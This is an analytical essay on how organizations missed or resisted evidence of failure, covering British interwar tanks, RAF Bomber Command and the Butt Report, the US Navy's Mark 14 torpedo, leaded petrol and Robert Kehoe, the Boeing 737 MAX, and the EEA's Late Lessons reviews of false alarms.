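The story of the machine gun is a familiar one, in which conservative officers resist a new weapon and soldiers suffer for it. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that scholars have heard this story so often that they neglect cases in which innovation does harm. Researchers have tended to count a change as an innovation only if it made an army more effective. Rosen left mistaken innovations out of his book because, after a long search, he had found no clear case in the American forces. Kuo knew of only two published studies in political science that theorized about the harm innovation can do. Geddes found the same selection problem in studies of economic growth. A field that selects its cases this way will naturally conclude that reformers are right and traditionalists wrong.

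Kuo's main example is the tank. Both the British and the German army created new armoured forces between the wars, so neither was resisting change. The Germans motorized the methods that armies had developed by 1918, in which infantry, artillery and tanks fight together. The British built armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with virtually no help from other troops. When the two armies met in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942, the British brigades did badly.

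Kuo argues that an army gambles like that when it has too much to do and too few resources. As its commitments grow and its budget shrinks, the old methods cannot meet the demand, so officers are drawn to a new one that seems able to do everything for less money. To pay for it, they cut existing forces before anyone has good evidence that the new ones work. When war comes, the new weapon can't win alone, the enemy exploits the loss of the old skills, and units have to relearn them under fire.

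Kuo presents the comparison as a test of whether the theory is plausible. It can hardly be more than that, because Britain and Germany differed in much besides their budgets, including their geography and the lessons each drew from the previous war. Testing the theory would also require cases of armies that were just as overstretched but innovated well. Still, unlike the usual story, the theory predicts that shortage will make an organization too credulous about new technology as often as too cautious.

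The British corrected their belief after defeat in the desert. In 1942 the army replaced one of the two tank brigades in each armoured division with an infantry brigade.

### British bombing and the Butt Report

RAF Bomber Command did not know where its bombs were landing, a simpler problem than the one the armies of 1914 had faced. Heavy daytime losses had driven it to fly mostly at night over a blacked-out continent, and it had little evidence of what its crews had attacked except their own reports. Most crews were surely honest, but a navigator who expected to be over Essen and saw fires below had good reason to think he was looking at Essen.

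Planners based their calculations on these reports. In January 1941 the Air Staff, the RAF's central planning body, proposed to cripple Germany's synthetic oil plants. It assumed that half the bombers sent would find their target, that bombs would land on average within 300 yards of the aiming point, and that 200 sorties (single-aircraft flights) could put a plant out of action for four months.

Better evidence was already available. In October 1940 Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, told Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, that he thought only one in three to one in five of his aircraft found their primary target. On 24 December a reconnaissance aircraft photographed two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen. By the RAF's count, 296 bombers had dropped more than 260 tons of high explosive on them, but neither plant had suffered major damage. The RAF's photographic interpreters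 sent their report to Portal and Peirse on 28 December. Sixteen days later Portal assured Winston Churchill, the prime minister, that the oil plan rested on actual experience of night operations.

Missing feedback therefore explains the crews' beliefs better than the Air Staff's. The planners also had a reason not to dwell on bad news. They wanted a much larger bomber force, and ministers who doubted that bombers could hit their targets would be less likely to pay for one. The records don't show that anyone suppressed the Gelsenkirchen photographs, and the photographs had an effect within a few months. By April 1941 the Air Staff had raised its estimate of the average aiming error to 600 yards in good moonlight and about 1,000 otherwise, though these figures were useful only if the aircraft had found the right town. It dropped the oil plan and looked for larger targets, such as railway yards.

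Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had his own doubts. By 1941 some bombers carried cameras that took a picture when the bombs dropped. In August Cherwell had David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, compare 633 of these photographs with what the crews had reported. The photographs came from more than 500 sorties, about a tenth of those flown in June and July. Butt counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target, a circle of more than 75 square miles.

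| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

Even these figures overstate the bombers' accuracy, because they leave out the aircraft, about a third of the total, that set off but never claimed to have attacked. Only about two in nine of all the bombers sent came within five miles of their targets.

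Bomber Command's senior officers disputed the report. Peirse wrote on the report that such poor accuracy could not have caused the known damage in Germany. Air Vice-Marshal Carr, who commanded one of the bomber groups, argued that a crew might have hit its target without photographing it. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, Peirse's senior staff officer, said that the weather had been unusually bad, that a tenth of the sorties was too small a sample, and that squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least.

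Saundby's last point is the most serious because it amounts to a charge of selective reporting. Sir Arthur Harris, later head of Bomber Command, believed the opposite, that commanders gave the cameras to their best crews. Either way, the choice of crews could not explain away the poor results over the Ruhr. For half of all claimed attacks there to have come within five miles of the target, crews without cameras would have had to succeed more than five times as often as crews with them. Butt himself acknowledged other weaknesses, including that nearly half the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing. But a post-war study that did not depend on his cameras found that 49% of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had landed in open country.

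Cherwell told Churchill that the figures, however inaccurate, were striking enough to show that better navigation was supremely important. Portal thought they might be "wide of the mark" but agreed with Cherwell. Within a month of the report he called night bombing perhaps the RAF's greatest operational problem, and he brought in scientists, better training and new tactics to address it. Peirse and his officers had not accepted the figures, but their superiors could act without their agreement.

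The Air Staff also concluded that if bombers could not hit a factory, they could aim at something as large as a city. In September 1941 it produced a plan to destroy 43 German towns with a combined population of 15 million. The planners based their calculation on the Luftwaffe's raid on Coventry in November 1940, which dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 people. They estimated that activity in the city had fallen by 63% the next morning and taken 35 days to recover. They supposed that four or five such raids in close succession would reduce activity to zero, and that after a sixth the city would never recover. Bombing every town once a month at the same rate would take 18,750 tons a month. They expected only a quarter of the aircraft to attack the right place, so the force would have to carry 75,000 tons. That required 4,000 heavy bombers, with which Portal thought he could break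 Germany in six months.

After their mistake about accuracy, the planners now assumed that one aircraft in four would find the target instead of one in two. But nobody had bombed a city six times on that scale, and their assumption about recovery was no better tested than the old one about accuracy. Churchill replied that everything learned since the war began suggested that the effects of bombing were greatly exaggerated. He reminded Portal that the Air Staff's prewar predictions of German raids had led Britain to provide 750,000 hospital beds for casualties (250,000 in the version he published later), and that it had never needed more than 6,000. The Air Staff admitted that those forecasts had been largely "crystal gazing", but it was now using similar methods to predict the effects of British bombing on Germany.

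Portal answered that German morale was much weaker than British morale, which he described as the consensus of informed opinion. He also pointed out that Britain had already planned its war production around bombing and would need an entirely new strategy without it. With France defeated, bombing was Britain's only means of attacking Germany directly. This resembles the situation Kuo describes, in which a force with too few ways to meet its commitments expects too much of a new one. In May 1942 Mr Justice Singleton, a judge whom the Cabinet had asked to review the dispute, doubted that Germany would withstand 12 or 18 months of increased bombing if Russia held out, but Germany fought for another three years.

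Bombing accuracy was easier to judge from photographs than the effect on morale, and after 1941 the RAF kept checking its crews' claims against photographs as new equipment came in. The Government of Canada's history of its air force describes a test of Gee, a radio navigation aid, in April 1942. Sixty-nine aircraft were sent to bomb Cologne using only their Gee readings. Some bombs hit the city and others fell up to ten miles away. Photographs from a later raid on Berlin showed Bomber Command how inaccurate its bombing still was. The Government of Canada also records that interpreters plotted 468 bombing photographs from that raid and found that only five came from within three miles of the aiming point.

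### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14, a torpedo that had three serious faults. It ran too deep. Its magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, often fired too early. Its contact exploder, meant to fire when the torpedo hit a ship's side, often failed. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had developed the weapon at its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. According to Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, the last fault was corrected 21 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

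In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon made 45 attacks and fired at least 96 torpedoes, but sank only three ships. After their captains complained, the bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor in January 1942. The team blamed poor maintenance, poor training and timid captains. Matthews quotes a staff officer who watched the team's torpedo expert inspect a crew at work. The expert quietly turned a gyroscope the wrong way, apparently to see whether anyone would notice. The officer noticed, and he said the expert found no other fault, but the report still blamed the crews.

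#### Tests that could not fail

A Mark 14 cost about $10,000, and peacetime budgets were small. In May 1926 the Newport torpedo station sank an old submarine with a torpedo carrying the new magnetic exploder. This was the last destructive test of a magnetic exploder before the war, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the U.S. Navy's history of its Bureau of Ordnance. In later tests, torpedoes with harmless heads passed under the target so that the Navy could recover and reuse them. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, adds that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, whereas the Japanese navy did so extensively.

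Newport's measurements failed to reveal the depth fault. A torpedo senses its depth from water pressure, and the Mark 14's designers had put the sensor where the flow of water around the moving torpedo gave a false reading. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that also sensed pressure and was mounted where the flow distorted its reading in the same way, so the two readings agreed. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as well, a cruder but independent test, but trusted the recorders when the results differed.

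The test heads hid another part of the problem because they had become lighter than real warheads. The two had once weighed about the same, but the bureau kept adding explosive to the warheads without making the test heads heavier. Fleet exercises could not expose the fault either, because crews set their torpedoes to pass beneath the target and nobody measured how far beneath.

The bureau had a warning in 1938, when half the torpedoes that destroyers fired in an exercise off California failed to work properly. Many came up with mud on their noses from water 90 feet deep. The bureau's investigator blamed rough handling. In 1939 a visiting physicist found four reasons why the magnetic exploder went off early and told the bureau that Newport was not testing it properly. The bureau ordered changes, but they were not enough. It also made matters worse by hiding the exploder until 1941 from the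 fleet that was going to use it.

#### One fault at a time

In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had taken command of submarines in the Southwest Pacific that spring, had a large fishing net hung across a bay at Albany in Western Australia. The submarine *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes through it, carrying loads as heavy as live warheads. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* reports that two torpedoes set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25 and 18 feet, and a third set to zero cut it at 11. The Bureau of Ordnance objected that the test was flawed, so Lockwood changed the procedure and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then ordered the bureau to run its own test. On 1 August 1942, after submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, the bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet deeper than set.

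Crews corrected for the error by setting a shallower depth, which exposed the second fault. Torpedoes that had been passing far below a ship now entered its magnetic field from the side, and many exploded up to 50 feet short. Near the equator, where much of the war took place, a ship's field spreads out more, which made early explosions more likely. Crews had trouble recognizing these explosions because they looked and sounded much like hits. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range and heard seven explosions, but did only minor damage. Submariners thought about a tenth of their torpedoes exploded early, but the bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2%.

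In the summer of 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder. (Cox dates the order to 24 June and *Torpedoes* to 24 July.) The submarines now depended entirely on the contact exploder, which exposed the third fault. In July the submarine *Tinosa* fired six torpedoes at a huge Japanese tanker from a poor angle and stopped it. *Tinosa*'s captain then moved into an ideal position and fired nine more, one or two at a time, but none exploded. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor.

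Lockwood, by then in command there, had torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. The third was a dud, and divers recovered it. His officers then used a crane to drop dummy warheads onto a steel plate from 90 feet, and 7 out of 10 failed. When they tilted the plate so that the warhead struck at an angle, the exploder worked every time. A square hit created so much friction that the firing pin could not strike hard enough. The *Tinosa*'s carefully aimed shots had failed because they hit squarely. Pearl Harbor's workshops made lighter pins, and on 30 September 1943 the submarine *Barb* left with the first 20 modified torpedoes.

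#### Why it took 21 months

The bureau had many reasons to protect its torpedo. Matthews, drawing largely on a television documentary, describes it as an elite organization where a leadership post was a step towards higher command, so other officers were reluctant to challenge it. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had led the design of the magnetic exploder in the 1920s, commanded submarines in Australia from 1943 and kept them using it after Nimitz's order, until a superior overruled him in the spring of 1944. Other people suffered for these mistakes, including a number of captains whom the Navy relieved of command for poor results that their torpedoes had helped to cause.

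But according to *Torpedoes*, the Navy's own history, the bureau was sincerely overconfident and was not trying to cover up past errors. Official histories can be lenient, but this one is severe about almost everything else, and some of the evidence supports its explanation. In January 1942, the same month in which its team blamed the crews at Pearl Harbor, the bureau volunteered that an older torpedo, the Mark 10, ran 4 feet too deep. It also received a very reassuring report from the Pacific submarine command in mid-1943, which listed over 600 hits and only nine contact exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired.

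Those numbers were badly wrong, perhaps partly because captains had reasons to misreport. Cox describes captains who secretly disabled their magnetic exploders after the Navy refused permission, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each. A captain who had disobeyed orders could hardly tell the bureau accurately how the exploder had performed, so the feedback the bureau relied on became less reliable. The bureau's habit of blaming captains gave them even less reason to be candid.

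*Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a history based on patrol reports and official letters, goes further and argues that the bureau's denial was inevitable and that sociological theories of knowledge predict each of its responses. That is a strong claim for a prediction made seventy years after the responses. The argument also has to explain why the same bureau gave way within weeks when Lockwood repeated his net test and King stepped in.

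The same officials also underrated Japan's Type 93 torpedo, which was faster than any other known torpedo and had a longer range and a larger warhead. In 1940 a Japanese informant gave details of it to the US naval attaché in Tokyo, but the bureau dismissed the report because it did not believe that Japan could have built a better torpedo than the bureau had. Cox counts seven American cruisers and nine destroyers among the ships that the Type 93 later sank, most of them hit while their crews thought they were out of range.

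The Navy could also be too cautious. It made aircraft drop their torpedo, the Mark 13, from very low and at very slow speeds because it believed this would prevent damage. After the Japanese shot down nearly every American torpedo bomber at the Battle of Midway in June 1942, tests showed that the angle at which the torpedo entered the water mattered most, and that a low, slow drop made it land flat and break. By 1944 aircraft were dropping improved versions from up to 800 feet at 260 knots. Meanwhile, the Navy had responded to Midway by carrying fewer torpedo bombers, and Cox thinks it sank fewer Japanese ships as a result.

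Something similar may have happened with the magnetic exploder. The bureau had improved versions ready by the autumn of 1943, but crews distrusted them, and nobody in the Pacific used them after April 1944. Like the users in the hot stove model, the submariners could then no longer find out whether their distrust was justified. It may have been, since Invention & Technology reports that the Navy had no reliable magnetic exploder until after the war.

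Captains complained about the Mark 14 for eighteen months, but the bureau could still believe that they were at fault. It could no longer do so after tests with a fishing net, a cliff and a crane, because anyone who doubted the results could repeat the tests. After more than a year and a half of war, the bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, wrote to Newport that much of the work then under way should have been finished years earlier, even on a peacetime budget. He ordered that the Navy never again adopt a torpedo device as standard until somebody had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

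## Industry and regulatory records on leaded petrol, the Boeing 737 MAX and other hazards

A torpedo crew can see a dud fail, but lead from car exhausts harms people slowly, and no doctor could have traced a child's learning difficulties to a particular street or tank of petrol. American companies sold leaded petrol for more than sixty years, and for about forty of those years most of the evidence on its safety came from research they paid for. Boeing and its regulator had much better feedback on the 737 MAX. They had flight recorder data about a week after the first crash, yet the aircraft kept flying until a second crash less than five months later.

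### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

Early car engines "knocked" when some of the fuel ignited too soon. In December 1921 chemists at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol prevented this. Kovarik (2005) recounts in *ETHYL* that Thomas Midgley, the chemist in charge, expected the additive to earn about $36 million a year. He also reports that scientists at several universities warned the company about its dangers. When the US Public Health Service asked about the risk to the public, Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, adds that Midgley was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

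Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and workers who made the additive began to hallucinate and die. In October 1924, five died within a week at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Needleman and Gee count at least 11 deaths at three sites, and Kovarik counts 19. Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the victims for ignoring instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

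The US Bureau of Mines had been testing exhaust from leaded petrol on animals, but General Motors was paying for the work and controlled when the results came out. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, had the right to approve drafts. The bureau even wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" in its internal letters. Within days of the New Jersey deaths, it published findings of little danger to the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

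On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, held a conference of less than seven hours to settle the dispute over leaded petrol. Everyone agreed that the factory deaths had to stop, and Robert Kehoe, a young physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, said that careful supervision could stop them. The critics had little data on the effects of exhaust in the streets. Kehoe told them that sales would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, but that nobody should discard so useful a material "on the basis of opinion" (quoted in Nriagu, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*). A New York hospital doctor who had treated some of the workers proposed instead that the company withhold leaded petrol until somebody had shown it to be safe.

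The two rules differ in who takes the risk while researchers look for evidence. Nriagu, drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, points out that Kehoe's rule suited Ethyl either way. If the exhaust was harmless, the company had been right to keep selling, and if it was harmful, the company could still sell petrol during the many years that proof would take.

Kehoe's side argued, with reason, that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe. A rule that demanded such proof would have stopped a great deal besides leaded petrol. But a regulator can ask instead for a study that would probably have found any harm, and no such study existed in 1925. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, told the conference that 27 months of sales should have revealed any poisonings. However, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from the month before in which Yandell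 Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

After the conference, a committee of seven scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might change that conclusion and said that the research must continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for more research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry.

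### Robert Kehoe and Clair Patterson

Kehoe became the country's dominant authority on lead. The industry built his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all but one dollar of his yearly salary, and he was Ethyl's medical director. He argued that lead is a natural part of the human body and that leaded petrol was therefore safe. He first compared men who handled the additive at a factory in Dayton, Ohio, with men who did other jobs there, and found lead in both groups. Critics objected that both groups had been exposed. Kehoe then went to a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead in the villagers too, and concluded that some lead was normal everywhere and did no harm.

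Both studies were badly flawed. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, explains that the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Kehoe had measured the lead in their dishes but dismissed it. Lead in his laboratory's chemicals, instruments and air also raised his readings.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the lead contamination while trying to date the Earth. He needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in rock, but stray lead contaminated his samples until he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry, and that city air contained about 2,000 times the natural concentration. He argued that the levels Kehoe called normal were typical of people at the time but far above natural levels.

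Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for a journal. He thought it naive and ignorant but recommended publication so that everyone could see its faults. At Senate hearings the next year, he testified that there was "not the slightest" evidence that traffic policemen, petrol-station attendants or ordinary motorists were breathing more lead than in 1937. He also said that Cincinnati's air contained less lead than before. Needleman replies that the earlier samples had come more often from industrial sites, which alone may explain the decline. Patterson told the senators that a separate monitoring network had found that lead in Cincinnati's air was increasing.

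In a 1992 letter to Needleman, Patterson said that Ethyl had offered him research money for favourable results, that he lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute soon afterwards, and that some of his university's trustees tried to have him fired. His account depends on his memory of events more than twenty years earlier.

### Blood lead after 1976

General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which are damaged by lead. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol to protect health as well, and the courts upheld the order in 1976. The country was now reducing lead in petrol partly to protect the converters, an experiment that nobody had been willing to carry out for public health.

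In a national health survey reported by the CDC, the US public health agency, the average level of lead in people's blood fell from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre between February 1976 and February 1980, a drop of 36.7%. The level fell in both sexes and in every race and age group, and the agency ruled out seasonal sampling and laboratory error as explanations. Refiners' use of lead fell by about half over roughly the same period. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the lead industry had claimed that lead in the air contributed negligibly to people's exposure. If that had been true, or if most of the lead in people's blood had been natural, cutting the lead in petrol should have made little difference.

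A survey like this can't rule out every other cause, since manufacturers were also reducing lead in paint and food, but analysts thought those changes were unlikely to explain the trend. In a later survey, the CDC found that average blood lead fell 78% between 1978 and 1991, to 2.8 micrograms.

The surveys showed where the lead came from but not how it affected health. Evidence of harm came mostly from studies of children, such as Needleman and colleagues (1979), which linked lead in milk teeth to lower IQ. Researchers later found effects on IQ at around 5 micrograms per decilitre of blood. The average American had three times that level in 1976, and in the 1960s the official threshold for concern about a child had been 60 micrograms.

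### Honest error, control of the evidence and money

Contaminated laboratories misled many scientists besides Kehoe, so his belief that lead was natural probably began as an honest error. He also did not try to block Patterson's paper when he reviewed it, which suggests that he was sincere, since someone who knew that lead was dangerous would have had a strong reason to do so. However, he had dismissed the lead in the villagers' dishes, and he stayed certain after Patterson showed him how his measurements could be wrong. Doctrinal lock-in could explain this, but so could the fact that his salary depended on the doctrine, and the record does not show which explanation is right.

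The industry could control the evidence without anyone lying. Critics needed research money to produce the data Kehoe demanded, and nearly all that money came from companies that had no interest in finding harm. Organizational incentives thus caused the lack of feedback about lead's effects. Significant federal money for research on lead and children became available after 1970, and Needleman published his tooth study within the decade.

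Financial interest is easiest to see where people contradicted themselves. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol blended with 30% alcohol, and praised alcohol as a fuel that did not knock. In April 1925 he told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material known to science that could prevent knock. He may have meant the only affordable one, though he did not say so. A penny's worth of lead treated a gallon, and he had put the price of alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon. Hayhurst, who told the conference that 27 months of sales had proved leaded petrol safe, was secretly a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week before the conference, he had written to the Public Health Service that he personally agreed with a colleague who wanted to stop the public from using lead, but feared that such restrictions would hold back progress.

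Critics of the industry have written most of this history, and the industry attacked Needleman. But the most damaging details come from letters, contracts and transcripts of the time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was much too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

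#### Four seconds

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and removed a second condition that had made false activation less likely. Boeing still did not classify a false activation in normal flight as serious enough to require protection against a single sensor failure. It assumed pilots would recognize the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds, because they already knew a procedure for a tail that moved on its own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepted this kind of assumption in its guidance.

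Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond quickly enough to a false activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, but did not tell the FAA. The final report by the Democratic majority of the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic.

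In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, also found that when Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it simulated the tail's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real failure, the control column also shook to warn of a stall and the instruments gave conflicting readings of speed and altitude, so airline crews had several problems to diagnose at once instead of the test pilots' one. The US Navy had made a similar mistake when it tested the Mark 14 torpedo with a warhead of the wrong weight.

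The night before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, a different crew had the same failure on board. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain's written report left out the shaking control column and the use of the cut-off switches. Mechanics therefore worked on the speed and altitude readings, and the next crew did not know that switching off the motor had saved the previous crew.

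Investigators disagreed about the pilots' role in the second crash. The Ethiopian crew also turned off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The American board agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but complained that the report said too little about the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at high power. Even if the American board is right, the crew's mistakes would not justify Boeing's assumption, which was supposed to predict how ordinary crews would behave, including how often they would make mistakes.

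#### What the FAA delegated

The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees check on the agency's behalf that an aircraft meets the rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. According to the House committee, several of the Boeing employees with this authority knew about the ten-second test, and none of them reported it.

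More FAA staff might not have solved the problem, because information also wasn't shared within the agency. The inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. Boeing asked those officials for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. As a result, the safety case relied on pilots reacting quickly to software they had never heard of. In January 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the delegation system effective, a much less critical view than the House committee's.

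Boeing had a strong incentive to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and more training. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them. He said he had not known about the changes to MCAS at the time, and a jury acquitted him.

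#### Why the MAX kept flying

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for recognizing and stopping the failure to their manuals. The order did not name MCAS. On 3 December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency decided that the new instructions made the aircraft safe enough to fly for the few months Boeing needed to correct the software.

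The engineers' estimate of fifteen fatal accidents was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it may seem, because it covered some 4,800 aircraft over several decades. If the fleet flew for 45 years, that was one accident for every 14,400 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year). The few hundred MAXs in service between the two crashes flew for only about 115 aircraft-years. On the FAA's figures, the chance of a second crash in that time was therefore less than 1%, even if the new instructions had no effect.

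However, the same figures also make the first crash very unlikely. The MAX had flown for roughly 150 aircraft-years before the Lion Air accident, so by those figures the chance of a crash by then was only about 1%. Either Lion Air had been extremely unlucky, or the FAA's estimate was too low. The agency could have made this comparison in December 2018.

The weakest part of the estimate was its assumption that only about one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. Only two crews had faced the failure in airline service. One had crashed, and the other had help from a third pilot, whose presence did not become public until the following March. The FAA was relying on much the same belief about pilots that had led Boeing to accept a single sensor.

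Missing feedback therefore explains much less here than for leaded petrol. Boeing's incentives explain why it hid the importance of MCAS, but the FAA's estimate looks more like a result of doctrinal lock-in. American aviation had long treated a trained crew as the last protection against this kind of failure. When a crash cast doubt on that protection, the FAA responded by issuing more instructions to crews.

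After the Ethiopian crash, regulators in China, the European Union and many other places grounded the MAX because the two accidents looked alike. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but did so the next day, when satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. Like Kehoe, the agency wanted proof of danger before it acted. The foreign regulators accepted the risk that the second crash would turn out to have a different cause, which would have made their decision an expensive false alarm. The FAA kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020 and required Boeing to make MCAS compare readings from both sensors.

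### Two volumes of late lessons

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of harmful substances and activities. The agency, which supplies environmental information to the European Union, chose well-known hazards with enough evidence to judge how governments had responded. It asked authors to identify the first credible scientific warning, the main actions that followed, and the costs and benefits of those actions, and told them to judge people by what was known at the time. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. For a second volume, published in 2013, the editors chose more cases with help from an advisory board and an academy of environmental health scientists.

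Asbestos had the longest delay between warning and action. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the sharp particles in asbestos dust were injuring workers. Britain decided to ban the last common type, white asbestos, a hundred years later, when about 3,000 people a year were dying of asbestos diseases there. For leaded petrol in the United States, the delay was about 50 years, from the warnings of 1922 to the order of 1973. In the Japanese city of Minamata, doctors identified a new disease in 1956, and investigators attributed it to waste from a chemical factory. The company, Chisso, kept using the process that released the mercury until 1968.

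These figures depend on which events mark the start and the end. Deane had seen damage to workers in dusty factories, not cancer in people with much lower exposure, and Britain regulated the dust in 1931. But Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, quote Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who already thought by 1934 that his colleagues had "badly missed" opportunities for discovery and prevention.

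Slow feedback was a large part of the problem with asbestos. In 1906 a doctor told a British government inquiry that factories were now controlling the dust, so disease was less likely. He could not have known whether the controls worked, because asbestos diseases take decades to develop. Researchers later concentrated on factory workers, although Gee (2012), in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings about Environment & Health Hazards*, says that insulation fitters and other users were at greater risk. Gee also quotes *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, which in 1967 called it "ludicrous" to outlaw a material that could save more lives than it endangered. The journal had no obvious financial reason to defend asbestos, which did prevent fires. One estimate Gee cites suggests the Netherlands could have avoided 34,000 of 56,000 deaths by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

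At Minamata, feedback was fast and incentives caused more of the harm. The European Environment Agency writes that Chisso knew it was releasing methylmercury and hindered research into the disease, while the government put industrial growth first. Doctors also mistakenly believed that the poison could not pass from a pregnant woman to her fetus, and at first missed the harm to unborn children.

The agency's twelve lessons from the first volume include monitoring health over the long term, looking for blind spots, testing technologies in real-world conditions, comparing alternatives, and keeping regulators independent of the companies they regulate. The histories of leaded petrol and the 737 MAX support all five. But the list is so broad that almost any failure will violate at least one lesson, and a lesson drawn only from missed warnings may be bad advice when the warning is wrong. The twelfth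 lesson, for example, is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern. The US government did so in 1976, when it vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu epidemic that did not occur.

### Testing the review of false alarms

The agency admitted that the warning had proved right in every case in the first volume. It had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions, but none of those they discussed was convincing enough to include. Critics could fairly object that such a collection makes every warning look justified. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, therefore searched for alleged false alarms in books, articles, websites and interviews. They found 88 and accepted four as genuine false alarms.

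A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had taken action and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. The other cases were sorted by the reason they were rejected.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine |
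| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

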